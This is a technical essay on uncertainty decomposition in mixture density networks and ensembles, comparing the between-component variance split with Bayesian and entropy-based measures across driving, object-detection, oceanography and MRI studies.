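A defender of the method can concede that the spread of the component means doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty and still argue that it is useful to a driver, because it should often rise on unfamiliar roads. Each component's mean is a separate function of the last hidden layer. The targets constrain these functions near the training data but not farther away, where ten functions with different parameters will often diverge.

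The loss does not require the mixture components to spread apart at inputs outside the training set, because training evaluates the NLL only at the training inputs. Two networks that output the same mixtures at those inputs have the same loss, even if the components spread apart elsewhere in one network and coincide in the other.

The mixing weights can also make the between-component variance too small to signal an unfamiliar input. For two components with weights π and 1 − π and means a distance d apart, this variance is π(1 − π)d². With means 4 apart, it is 4 when the weights are equal, but only 0.016 when one weight is 0.999. In networks built from rectified linear units, a common type that makes the outputs piecewise linear in x, the problem generally gets worse with distance from the training data. Far from the data, the raw weights usually separate in proportion to the distance, so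 the softmax drives one mixing weight toward 1 exponentially fast, while the means separate only linearly. The between-component variance therefore falls toward zero at inputs extremely unlike the training data. Choi and colleagues used a different type of unit, whose output levels off.

The warning about unfamiliar inputs depends on training choices. The quarter with no training data stood out more clearly as Choi and colleagues increased the weight decay, a penalty on large network parameters. A user who has no examples of the unfamiliar inputs can't tell which setting will make the warning work.

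The most informative test of the alarm, in *Towards Defensive Autonomous Driving* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2021), involved two of the same researchers. The team trained an MDN with ten components on 42,400 moments of normal driving to predict the driver's steering and acceleration. They then recorded about 20,000 moments of abnormal driving, such as swerving and near-collisions, and checked whether the network's uncertainty was higher during these.

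Their score, the AUROC, is the probability that a random abnormal moment gets a higher value than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They compared the between-component variance with the entropy of the mixing weights, which ignores the means, and with the reconstruction error of a separate network that had learned to reproduce its input. The networks received either one moment or five consecutive ones. These are the scores on straight roads:

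| Abnormal driving | Between-component variance, one moment | Between-component variance, five moments | Weight entropy, one moment | Weight entropy, five moments | Reconstruction error, one moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable driving | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Failing to keep lane | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Dangerous lane change | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
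| Dangerous overtaking | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Near-collision | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The between-component variance worked well as an alarm when the driver's own car behaved oddly. With one moment as input, it was close to guessing for overtaking and near-collisions, where the positions of other vehicles were unusual. The input included those positions, and the reconstruction error picked them up, so the information was available. With five moments, the between-component variance improved on everything except lane keeping. The within-component variance was a poor alarm throughout, scoring below 0.65 with one moment and mostly below 0.5 with five.

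Oh and colleagues recommend using the between-component variance together with the reconstruction error, which is sensible because each detected situations that the other missed. It would be risky to trust either without testing, because a measure's performance can depend on the input, as the weight entropy's did. The weight entropy beat the between-component variance in four of the five situations with one moment as input, but lost in all five with five moments, where it was sometimes worse than guessing.

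The high scores may also overstate how well the method works. All the abnormal driving took place on a test track, whereas more than half of the normal driving took place on public roads. Some of the difference in uncertainty could therefore reflect the location rather than the danger.

### Who adopted the split

The idea spread quickly as a way to get both kinds of uncertainty with little computation. Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues' survey for autonomous vehicles, *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (2020), presented it as an established method. They credited MDNs with this advantage but rated their calibration "Bad", because a study of steering had found them overconfident, and rated that of deep ensembles "Good". In astronomy, *Astronomical Image Quality Prediction based on Environmental and Telescope Operating Conditions* (2020) applied the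 same two formulas to a mixture of 50 beta distributions, which are confined to a fixed range. It treats the between-component variance as a sign that similar training examples are scarce.

A prominent later use is in object detection, where a network draws boxes around objects in an image and names them. In *Active Learning for Deep Object Detection via Probabilistic Modeling*, Choi (a different Choi), Elezi and colleagues (2021) used MDNs with four components to decide which images people should label next. This task could be a good test of the split, because a new label can reduce the model's ignorance but not the noise. If the between-component variance measures ignorance, images chosen by it should be more useful to label than images chosen by the within-component variance.

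The researchers started with 2,000 labeled images and added 1,000 at a time. The scores are mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, in percent:

| How they chose new images | With 3,000 images | With 4,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 66.36 | 68.47 |
| "Aleatoric" score for boxes | 67.06 | 68.84 |
| "Epistemic" score for boxes | 66.75 | 69.01 |
| "Aleatoric" score for names | 67.09 | 68.75 |
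| "Epistemic" score for names | 66.51 | 68.95 |
| Highest of the four scores | 67.32 | 69.43 |
| Dropout, 25 runs | 67.10 | 69.39 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 67.11 | 69.26 |

The "aleatoric" scores did better in the first round and the "epistemic" scores in the second, by margins similar to the variation between repeated runs. Choi, Elezi and colleagues got the best results by taking the highest of the four scores. This rule matched dropout and the ensemble with far less computation, taking 0.03 seconds per pass compared with 0.69 for dropout and 0.09 for the ensemble. But its success doesn't depend on the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" being right. The comparison with the ensemble doesn't test the labels either, because the researchers ranked images for the ensemble by the average entropy of its class predictions rather than by how much its members disagreed.

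*Towards Reliable Parameter Extraction in MEMS Final Module Testing Using Bayesian Inference*, a paper on testing tiny mechanical sensors, is more cautious. It states that an MDN captures only aleatoric uncertainty, but adds that Choi and colleagues had argued otherwise for networks with several mixture components.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

The split was still in use in November 2025, when Eksen and colleagues used it to choose where to place temperature sensors in the Baltic Sea. Their network receives a few measurements and predicts the temperature everywhere else as a mixture of two Gaussians. They put each new sensor where they expected it to reduce the average between-component variance the most. With up to ten sensors, this generally gave smaller errors than reducing the total variance did. They tested the method on only one day, January 1, 2022, and left a comparison with ensembles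 for future work.

In their version of the mixed-functions test, each training task used either sin(x) or cos(x) throughout for negative x, whereas the original drew targets from both. The two functions never meet between −2 and 0, the range where a task could use either, so one noise-free measurement there reveals which function is in use. The formula for the between-component variance is the same as in 2017, but with these data it measures uncertainty that another observation can remove.

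The Baltic results are harder to reconcile with the split. Eksen and colleagues found that the "aleatoric" part was often much larger than the "epistemic" part. But they used simulated temperatures and assumed that sensors would measure them perfectly, so a sensor at any location would remove all the uncertainty there. By their own standard, uncertainty is epistemic if more measurements can remove it, so most of the "aleatoric" part seems to be mislabeled.

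Recent papers use different names for the between-component variance. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) labels it "Epistemic / Multi-modal", which covers both missing knowledge and the existence of several valid answers. *EnSol* (2026), a model that predicts how well molecules dissolve, uses a mixture of three Gaussians and the same formula, but calls the term "mixture-induced uncertainty". That name is safer because it doesn't imply a cause.

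Several other papers from 2026 treat all the uncertainty in a single MDN's output as aleatoric. Wimer, Mueller and colleagues (2026) do this in *Benchmarking the performance of uncertainty quantification methods for neural network-based interatomic potentials*, which compares models that predict the energy of groups of atoms and the forces on them. They estimate epistemic uncertainty with ensembles. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) counts the mixture's whole variance as aleatoric and estimates epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between five separately trained networks.

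*VAR-PZnn* (2026) does the same with 50 dropout runs instead of an ensemble. It uses the colors and brightness changes of active galaxies to estimate their redshifts, which measure how much the expansion of the universe has stretched the galaxies' light. Galaxies at quite different redshifts can have the same colors, so the paper explicitly counts the separation between components as part of the aleatoric uncertainty.

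The choice between these conventions can greatly change how much of the variance counts as epistemic. The two-component example from earlier has a within-component variance of 0.70 and a between-component variance of 2.16. Under the 2017 proposal, 76 percent of its total variance is epistemic, whereas under the convention in *VAR-PZnn*, all of the variance would be aleatoric.

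## Why can the fit of a single network not tell the two kinds apart?

El-Laham and colleagues write that the two kinds of uncertainty "cannot be disentangled in MDNs". They say this in half a sentence, without proof, to explain why an MDN is not really an ensemble. The remark is correct if it means that no formula applied to one trained MDN's output is guaranteed to separate noise from ignorance, but too strong if it means that the output never reflects ignorance.

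### Two worlds with the same best fit

Suppose a network has to predict a test reading for machine parts from their serial numbers. Every reading is close to −1 or +1, with a measurement error of standard deviation 0.1, and the factory tests each part once. Now imagine two versions of this factory:

- **World A:** each part gives −1 or +1 at random every time someone tests it.
- **World B:** each part always gives the same answer, apart from the measurement error. Half the parts are of each kind, but the serial numbers follow no pattern that would let the network tell which.

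For a part that was not in the training data, an MDN's best prediction in either world is a mixture with π = (0.5, 0.5), μ = (−1, 1) and σ = 0.1. The within-component variance is 0.01 and the between-component variance is 1. Nobody can improve on this prediction in world A, but in world B anyone who had tested the part before could reduce the total variance from 1.01 to 0.01.

A formula that uses only the mixture must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one of them. Under the 2017 proposal of Choi and colleagues, 99 percent of the variance counts as epistemic, which is right in world B but wrong in world A, where all of it is aleatoric. A formula that counted all of the variance as aleatoric would be wrong in world B.

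If a fair coin decided each part's kind in advance, any particular sequence of n signs has probability 1/2ⁿ in both worlds. The data sets therefore have exactly the same distribution, and so does everything a program can compute from them, including the loss during training, the validation loss and the differences between repeated runs. A large network might memorize the training parts, but it could do so equally well in either world, and this would not improve its predictions for new parts. A second reading of the same part would distinguish the worlds, because the two readings would always have the same sign in world B but only half the time in world A. Training on paired responses uses this difference.

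Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) give a similar example with coins in *Experts Don't Cheat*. A well-calibrated model may put the chance of heads at 50 percent because the coin is fair, or because it cannot tell apart coins with opposite biases. They add that with only one response per input, it is in general impossible to tell how close a model is to the truth without assumptions about the truth.

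Those assumptions matter a lot in practice. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that most data sets have at most one observation at each input, so even estimating a probability there requires assuming that nearby inputs behave alike. World B is built to break this assumption. If all the parts with low serial numbers gave −1 and all the others gave +1, a network would soon learn the boundary, and the between-component variance would nearly vanish away from it. The example therefore shows what can go wrong when nothing is known about the pattern, but it doesn't show that separation fails in every real problem.

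### Nearly the same curve, but a different split

The two worlds share one mixture. The opposite can also happen, with several mixtures describing practically the same curve and splitting its variance differently. Suppose the targets at some input follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. All the mixtures in this table have that mean and variance:

| Mixture | Between-component share of the variance | Density at 0 | Extra NLL per example |
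|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian with variance 1 | 0% | 0.399 | 0 |
| Two equal components at −0.5 and 0.5, each with variance 0.75 | 25% | 0.390 | 0.0004 |
| Three components at −1.22, 0 and 1.22, each with variance 0.5 and with weights 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 | 50% | 0.418 | 0.0011 |

The two-component curve differs from the single Gaussian by at most 0.009. Even with 10,000 targets from this one input, choosing the curve with the lower NLL would give the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time. An MDN usually has only one target at each input and has to rely on targets at nearby inputs for the rest. The loss is nearly the same for all these mixtures, so the starting weights or chance variation in the sample can determine whether the between-component share is 0, 25 or 50 percent. With enough narrow components, the share can get arbitrarily close to 100 percent while the curve stays arbitrarily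 close to the single Gaussian.

Unlimited data would remove the ambiguity, because two different sets of distinct Gaussians cannot add up to exactly the same density. But the unique split would still describe only the shape of the curve. If a physicist knew from theory that the noise was an equal mixture of Gaussians at −0.5 and 0.5, the between-component share would be 25 percent even though there would be no ignorance.

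### One set of parameters

The usual argument against a single network comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats the parameters θ as unknown and gives each possible value a probability in light of the training data D. The prediction averages over all of them, and its variance splits in the same way as the variance of a mixture:

Var(y|x, D) = E_θ[Var(y|x, θ)] + Var_θ(E[y|x, θ])

The term E_θ[Var(y|x, θ)] is the predicted variance averaged over plausible settings of the parameters, and is usually called aleatoric. The term Var_θ(E[y|x, θ]) measures how much the predicted mean varies across those settings, and is called epistemic. An ensemble estimates both terms from a handful of trained networks.

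Training an MDN produces one value of θ. A single value has zero variance, so the epistemic term is zero and all the predictive variance, including the variance between components, is counted as aleatoric. The epistemic term is zero because the method uses only one θ, so it would be the same after ten training examples or ten million.

Many researchers treat the spread that a single network predicts as data uncertainty only. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, uses a network with a mean and a variance output for data uncertainty, and requires dropout, an ensemble or another such method for model uncertainty. Yi and Bessa (2025), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, likewise say that networks with these two outputs cannot predict epistemic uncertainty. Ghosh and Barnett classify the whole density of an MDN as aleatoric.

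El-Laham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own method, which gives each component its own network and fits the mixture with expectation maximization. The separate networks make it look much more like an ensemble than an MDN does. But they acknowledge that training still yields a single set of parameters for the whole mixture, and they add dropout to account for epistemic uncertainty.

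Those who defend the split can answer that the components themselves are the rival hypotheses, with the mixing weights as their probabilities. The likelihood that an MDN maximizes doesn't fit this interpretation. Take several targets y₁, y₂, … observed at the same input. An MDN gives them the joint density

Π_i Σ_k π_k N(y_i; μ_k, σ_k²)

whereas rival hypotheses with probabilities w_k would give

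Σ_k w_k Π_i N(y_i; μ_k, σ_k²)

The MDN's formula allows each target to come from a different component, while the formula for rival hypotheses assumes that one true component produced all the targets. For two readings of one machine part, the MDN's formula gives each of the four combinations of signs a probability of 1/4, as in world A. The formula for rival hypotheses gives two minuses a probability of 1/2, two pluses 1/2 and a mixed pair almost 0, as in world B.

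The two formulas are identical for one reading, so single readings could not separate the worlds. As readings of one part accumulate, the probability w_k of a true hypothesis approaches 1, while a mixing weight π_k settles at the proportion of targets that belong to component k. A mixing weight therefore estimates how often an outcome occurs, not how likely a hypothesis is to be true.

The Bayesian argument depends on defining epistemic uncertainty as variation across plausible parameters. Someone who doesn't accept that definition has no reason to accept that this uncertainty is zero for a single network. The two-worlds example is stronger in this respect because it assumes only that a repeated test can remove the spread in one world but not in the other.

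### Scarce data and lumped inputs

A model's predictions can be wrong because it was trained on too few examples, or because it treats different inputs as if they were the same. These problems need different remedies, but an MDN's output may not reveal either one.

Scarce data is the simpler case. Suppose that at some input three targets were near −1 and three near +1. The weights with the lowest NLL are 0.5 and 0.5, and they would be the same with 3,000 targets near each value. If all proportions seemed equally plausible beforehand, the true proportion of targets near +1 has a 95 percent probability of lying between 18 and 82 percent given the small sample, and between 48.7 and 51.3 percent given the large one. The mixture has no output that records this difference in precision.

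Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, analyze the lumping of inputs. They write [x] for the set of all inputs to which a model gives the same density as it gives to x. The model is calibrated if this density equals the average of the true densities over that set. A calibrated model can therefore be wrong at every single input, provided that its errors cancel out within the set. Their theorem states that the variance of such a model is

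σ²(x) = average over [x] of the true variances + variance over [x] of the true means

The average of the true variances is aleatoric. The variance of the true means is epistemic, because it arises only from lumping together inputs that have different answers. Johnson and colleagues call this part of the error the grouping loss. In the machine-parts example, the theorem gives the following:

| | World A | World B |
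|---|---|---|
| Average of the true variances | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Variance of the true means | 0 | 1 |
| Within-component variance of the MDN | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Between-component variance of the MDN | 1 | 1 |

The theorem is about the total variance, so it applies to one Gaussian as well as to a mixture. Foglia and colleagues also considered a network that predicts two targets for each input. The covariance between its two predictions could in principle reveal lumping. But they prove that if the second target in the training data is a copy of the first, the covariance equals the total variance and does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

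Perfect calibration is a strong assumption that by definition rules out errors from scarce data, so the theorem covers only the ignorance that comes from lumping. An MDN trained on few examples is usually not calibrated, and its predicted variance can be smaller than the variance of the true noise alone.

More data can reduce lumping only if the model is able to learn the difference between the inputs it lumps together. Foglia and colleagues give the example of a model that makes the same prediction at x and −x although the true answers differ, and they suggest that more data could reduce such errors. But a network that is symmetric by design will keep making them no matter how much data it has.

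Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, tested the two causes separately in a classification problem where they knew the true probabilities. The true boundary between the classes was curved. They compared a model that could draw only straight boundaries with a neural network that could represent the curve, and repeated each setting 100 times. As the data increased, the neural network approached the truth, but the straight-line model remained more uncertain than it should have been. In another experiment, they fixed the data at 20,000 examples and varied the width of the neural network. Networks with one or two hidden units were too uncertain, and the excess uncertainty vanished in wider ones.

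Anyone who had only added data would have mistaken that excess for noise. This mistake matters for MDNs because a small or underfitted network will use wide or widely separated components to account for a pattern it missed.

Ignorance can also make the predicted spread too small. With only 200 examples, the wide networks of Alamri and colleagues nearly memorized the data and became overconfident. Even the network that could represent the truth predicted too small a spread at first, and the spread grew as the data increased and the predictions improved. So a user can't assume that a model's variance shrinks as it learns more, or that a narrow prediction is well informed.

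### Could a different loss help?

A network could output a distribution over distributions instead of one mixture. For example, it could give a range of plausible values for each mixing weight, with wider ranges where data are scarce. But it is hard to find a loss that makes these ranges the right width.

For ordinary densities, a forecaster gets the lowest expected NLL only by stating the distribution they actually believe. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper. A loss is proper if an honest statement does at least as well as any other.

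Bengs and colleagues (2022) examined two losses that researchers had used for the wider task in classification. One averages the ordinary loss over every distribution in the forecaster's range. Because the NLL is convex, this average is never lower than the loss of the average distribution. The forecaster therefore does best by stating the average distribution with complete certainty. After three heads in six coin tosses, for example, it would do best to claim full certainty that the chance of heads is exactly 0.5.

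The other loss adds a penalty for being too certain. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, in which all chances of heads are equally plausible. With the NLL as the ordinary loss and a share h of heads, the best statement is a beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions, with parameters 1 + h/λ and 1 + (1 − h)/λ. The number of tosses N doesn't appear in it. Bayes' rule with the same uniform starting point gives the parameters 1 + Nh and 1 + N(1 − h), so the two agree only if λ = 1/N. This table shows the standard deviation of the stated chance of heads when half the tosses are heads:

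| Tosses | Bayes' rule | Loss with λ = 1 | Loss with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.224 | 0.250 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.250 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.250 | 0.049 |

The user has to build the right amount of uncertainty into λ instead of learning it from the data. Bengs and colleagues prove more generally that such a loss fails when λ is too large, because the stated uncertainty never disappears, and when λ is too small, because there is none from the start. They acknowledge that their theorems don't cover the values in between. For the NLL with a uniform starting point, the beta formula covers those values too, since the spread stays above zero for every positive λ, however many tosses there are.

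Their simulations are less convincing. The stated uncertainty shrank as tosses accumulated, which cannot happen under this loss. The results depend almost entirely on N/λ. For a fair coin, the entropy (a measure of how spread out the stated distribution is) was 6.53 both for 100 tosses with λ = 0.1 and for 10,000 tosses with λ = 10. We would expect this if the program applied the penalty once to the whole data set instead of once per toss. The simulations confirm that λ controls the stated uncertainty, but they don't seem to test the loss in the theorems.

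No other loss of this type can succeed. Suppose one forecaster is certain that a coin is fair, and another is certain that it has two heads or two tails but has no idea which. Both give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss. If the loss depends only on the statement and the result of one toss, both forecasters expect the same loss from any given statement. The same statements are therefore best for both, so the loss cannot make honesty the only best choice for both. The argument also applies to numerical targets, as the readings in worlds A and B show.

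Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, reached the same conclusion with a longer argument. They write cautiously that "there seems to be no" strictly proper loss for statements about epistemic uncertainty. For regression, they prove the stronger result that a loss is not even proper if it meets either of two conditions.

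Besides continuity, one condition of the theorem is that the loss is lower exactly when the overall predicted mean is closer to the target. The theorem appears to claim too much here, because the squared error of the predicted mean meets this condition and an honest statement minimizes its expected value. The proof chooses a belief to satisfy an inequality, but the inequality changes with the belief, and for squared error no belief satisfies it. Squared error still cannot tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, because it ignores how uncertain the forecaster claims to be.

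The other condition is that some hedged statement has a lower expected loss than a fully certain statement even when the certain one is true. This is close to assuming the conclusion, but it is still informative because Bengs and colleagues show that the loss of deep evidential regression, an existing method that outputs a distribution over Gaussians, meets the condition.

They attribute the failure to the wrong type of training data. To learn a distribution over distributions in the ordinary way, a network would need a sample of distributions for each input. But each input has only one true distribution, and the data contain a single target drawn from it. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and start from a prior, an assumption about which distributions are plausible before any data arrive. The prior then influences how much uncertainty remains.

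### What the arguments leave open

The arguments rule out a guarantee that the fit of a single network can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, but a correlation is still possible, such as the one that made the between-component variance a useful warning signal in some of the driving tests.

Outside knowledge can also supply the information that the fit lacks. Suppose an engineer knows that every machine part has one true value and that the instrument's error variance is 0.01. If a calibrated MDN predicts a variance of 1.01, the remaining 1.00 must be ignorance. The engineer can separate the two kinds of uncertainty with a single network only because this knowledge already rules out world A.

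However, a quantity that detects out-of-distribution inputs well does not necessarily measure ignorance. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to represent uncertainty, lists three studies in which measures labeled aleatoric detected such inputs better than measures labeled epistemic. By the usual account, the epistemic measures should have done better.

### Is the division itself sound?

Some researchers think the more basic problem is the idea that uncertainty comes in exactly two kinds. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that people use the two words for too many different quantities. "Aleatoric" can mean the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the test data, or the average uncertainty of the currently plausible models. These quantities can all differ.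 For example, even after unlimited data, the straight-line model would stay more uncertain than the randomness of the data justifies.

"Epistemic" has a similar range of meanings. It can mean how much a prediction would sharpen with unlimited data, how uncertain the parameters are, or how much the next observation is expected to reveal about them. MDNs show why uncertainty about parameters is a poor substitute for uncertainty about predictions. Swapping two components changes θ but not the density, so a network with ten different components has more than 3.6 million equivalent orderings. Uncertainty about the ordering adds to uncertainty about θ but doesn't affect any prediction.

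*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* uses its example of the hidden yes-or-no fact to show formally that the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty can contradict the standard definition. The measure is the mutual information between the unknown fact and the target, which is how much knowing the fact would reduce uncertainty about the target. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined, however, as the part that more training data would remove. In the example, the measure counts all the uncertainty as epistemic, yet no amount of the usual data reduces it. The paper proposes three categories: noise, ignorance that more of the same data would remove, and ignorance that only a different source of data would remove. World B belongs in the last category, because single readings of other parts never reduce the uncertainty, while another reading of the same part does.

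The boundary also depends on the choice of inputs, as in the skin-lesion example. If the factory deleted the serial numbers from the data, world B's spread would count as aleatoric, although neither the parts nor the MDN's best prediction would change. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is clear only within a chosen model of the situation. A physics review, *Machine Learning* (2025), adds that researchers use the two terms inconsistently and that the terms don't correspond neatly to physicists' concepts.

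Others defend the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and co-authors accept in a 2026 paper that the boundary depends on the setup, but attribute the reported failures to flaws in particular mathematical frameworks. On their view, the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one setting and epistemic in another without contradiction, as long as researchers state which of the amount of data, the measured variables or the class of models may change. Alamri and colleagues largely agree, and ask researchers to name the resource that would reduce an uncertainty whenever they call it reducible.

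That requirement is sensible, and it makes the claim about MDNs more precise without weakening it. In the factory, the resource is a second test of the same part. This second test would remove nearly all of the spread in world B and none in world A, whatever we call the difference. The MDN's output is the same in both worlds.

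## What does an ensemble add, and does every ensemble separate the two?

An ensemble gives several predictive distributions for the same input, while a single MDN gives only one. Differences between these distributions can be treated as epistemic uncertainty only if each network is trained to model all the data on its own. Some models that look like ensembles instead divide the data among their networks, and the predictions of those networks would differ even with unlimited data.

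### Splitting the variance between members

Suppose an ensemble has M networks, called members, and member m predicts a density with mean μ̄_m and variance V_m at some input. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the M densities. To draw from it, one can pick a member at random and then draw y from that member's density, just as one draws from a mixture by picking a component. The same derivation therefore gives

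Var(y|x) = (1/M) Σ_m V_m + (1/M) Σ_m (μ̄_m − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the members' means. The average of the members' variances is the spread that remains within a typical member's prediction, so users read it as aleatoric. The variance of the members' means shows how much the members disagree, and users read it as epistemic.

A simple case shows why this reading is reasonable. Suppose someone estimates a constant from n targets with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and knows nothing else about the constant. Bayes' rule gives the constant a posterior variance of 1/n, which shrinks with more data, while the noise variance stays at 1. The variance of a new target is therefore 1 + 0.1 after ten targets and 1 + 0.001 after 1,000.

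In the simple case, doubling the noise variance also doubles the uncertainty about the constant, because noisier targets carry less information. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) applies the split to linear regression, but its statement that the noise variance "has nothing to do with the epistemic uncertainty" is too strong.

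In this example, if every member of a deep ensemble fits a constant to the same ten targets, they all find the same average, so the variance of their means is 0 instead of 1/n = 0.1. Neural networks disagree because their loss has many good solutions and different starting weights lead to different ones, but nothing guarantees that this disagreement has the right size. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (Busk, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about its own ensemble, and rescales the total variance to match the errors on data held out from training. Rescaling can correct the total, but not how it divides into the two kinds of uncertainty.

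### An ensemble of MDNs

If the members are MDNs, each V_m already contains both the within-component and the between-component variance of that member's mixture. The ensemble split therefore counts the distance between a member's own components as aleatoric. Let member 1 be the two-component mixture from earlier, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and let member 2 have the same components with equal weights:

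| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Within-component variance | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.6625 |
| Between-component variance | 2.16 | 2.25 | 2.205 |
| Total variance | 2.86 | 2.875 | 2.8675 |

Each member's mean is 0.15 from the average, so the epistemic part is 0.15² = 0.0225, less than 1 percent of the ensemble's total variance of 2.89. Applying the 2017 proposal to each mixture alone would have given an epistemic part of about 2.2. Both networks predict that y falls near −1 or near 2, with only slightly different probabilities for each.

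Two members are too few for a reliable estimate. With M members, the formula gives on average only (M − 1)/M of the variance among all the networks that the same training could produce, which is half for two members and 80 percent for five. Dividing by M − 1 instead of M corrects this underestimate on average and gives 0.045 here.

The split depends on the individual members, and nobody can recover it from their combined density. Alamri and colleagues point out that different sets of members can have the same total uncertainty but divide it differently. In the example, the combined density is a mixture of the two components with weights 0.55 and 0.45. Several ensembles could produce it:

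| Members | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|
| Both predict the two components with weights 0.55 and 0.45 | 2.89 | 0 |
| One predicts weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the other 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.8675 | 0.0225 |
| One predicts only the component at −1, the other only the one at 2, and they count for 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.6625 | 2.2275 |

The last row has the same arithmetic as the 2017 proposal.

Casali, Brusaferri and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Framework for Uncertainty Quantification of Voxel-wise Supervised Models*, used an ensemble of five MDNs with ten components each to infer tissue properties from MRI scans of mouse brains. They trained the networks on simulated signals. The hardest property to infer describes the movement of blood in the smallest vessels. In the real scans, its aleatoric standard deviation was 30.6 percent of the range used in the simulations, and its epistemic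 standard deviation was 2.3 percent.

On real scans, an ensemble of five single-Gaussian networks with the same hidden layers and training data had an epistemic standard deviation of 6.6 percent, almost three times the MDN ensemble's 2.3 percent. So the amount of epistemic uncertainty also depends on the kind of density that the members predict. Casali and colleagues attribute the raised epistemic values in real scans to a mismatch with the simulations. For this property, the single-Gaussian results support this explanation, since the value was at most 3.5 percent on simulated scans. The MDN results support it much more weakly, since the value was up to 2.0 percent on simulated scans.

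### Members that differ only in shape

The variance of the means can miss disagreement between members completely. Suppose one member predicts that y is near −1 or 1 with equal probability, and another predicts that y is near −1.41, 0 or 1.41, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. All the components have a standard deviation of 0.05. Both densities have a variance of about 1 and a mean of 0, so the variance of the means, which is the epistemic part, is zero. But the densities barely overlap, and the second puts half its probability near 0, where the first puts almost none.

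A measure based on entropy catches this. The entropy H of a density is the average of −log p(y|x) when y follows that density, and it is higher for more spread-out densities. The epistemic part is the entropy of the combined density minus the average entropy of the members:

I = H(combined density) − (1/M) Σ_m H(density of member m)

This is the mutual information between the target and the choice of member, or how much a target would reveal about which member produced it. It is zero if all members predict the same density and cannot exceed log M. In the example it is log 2, or 0.69, the highest possible value for two members, because one target would identify the member. For the two MDNs with slightly different weights, it is at most 0.005. *Normalizing Flow Ensembles for Rich Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Modeling* (2023) uses this measure to find inputs where each member is confident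 but the ensemble as a whole is uncertain.

The entropy measure also has a flaw, because it ignores the distance between predictions. If one member predicts a narrow peak near 0 and another predicts one near 1, the mutual information is log 2. It is still log 2 if the second peak is near 1,000, although the variance of the means rises from 0.25 to 250,000. A user who cares about the size of errors should therefore look at the variance too. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) notes that variance is the natural measure if the loss is squared error, and entropy if it is the NLL. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* extends this idea to a family of losses, each with its own way of splitting the uncertainty.

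### The cost of the entropy measure

The entropy of a Gaussian mixture has no exact formula, but one can estimate it by drawing samples from the combined density and averaging −log p(y|x) over them. With eight members of eight components each, every sample requires evaluating 64 Gaussian densities, so 1,000 samples take 64,000 evaluations for a single input. Targets with more dimensions usually need more samples.

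Berry and Meger (2023), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators*, avoid sampling by comparing the members in pairs:

Î = −(1/M) Σ_i log[(1/M) Σ_j exp(−D(p_i, p_j))]

D measures how different two members' densities are. Î is zero if all members agree, because every D is then zero, and it equals log M if they differ completely. Depending on the choice of D, Î is a lower or an upper bound on the true value. Berry and Meger report that the method is up to 100 times as fast as sampling. But it needs an exact formula for D. Such formulas exist for pairs of Gaussians but not generally for pairs of mixtures, so the method doesn't apply directly to an ensemble of MDNs.

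Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, solve this by comparing individual components. They subtract an upper bound on each member's entropy from a lower bound on the entropy of the combined density, so the result cannot exceed the true mutual information. With 64 components, this takes 4,096 pairwise comparisons per input. For the two members that differ only in shape, the bound is 0.54 and the true value is 0.69.

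The paper presents the bound as a guarantee that an input has at least the stated amount of epistemic uncertainty. With many target dimensions, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing, because mutual information is never negative. The lower bound on the entropy of one Gaussian is too low by ½ log(e/2), or 0.153, in every dimension, so with M members and c dimensions the result cannot exceed log M − 0.153c. With eight members and 20 dimensions, that is −0.99. The same problem affects two of the paper's three tests. The bound can still be useful for ranking inputs, because a shortfall that is the same for every input doesn't change their order.

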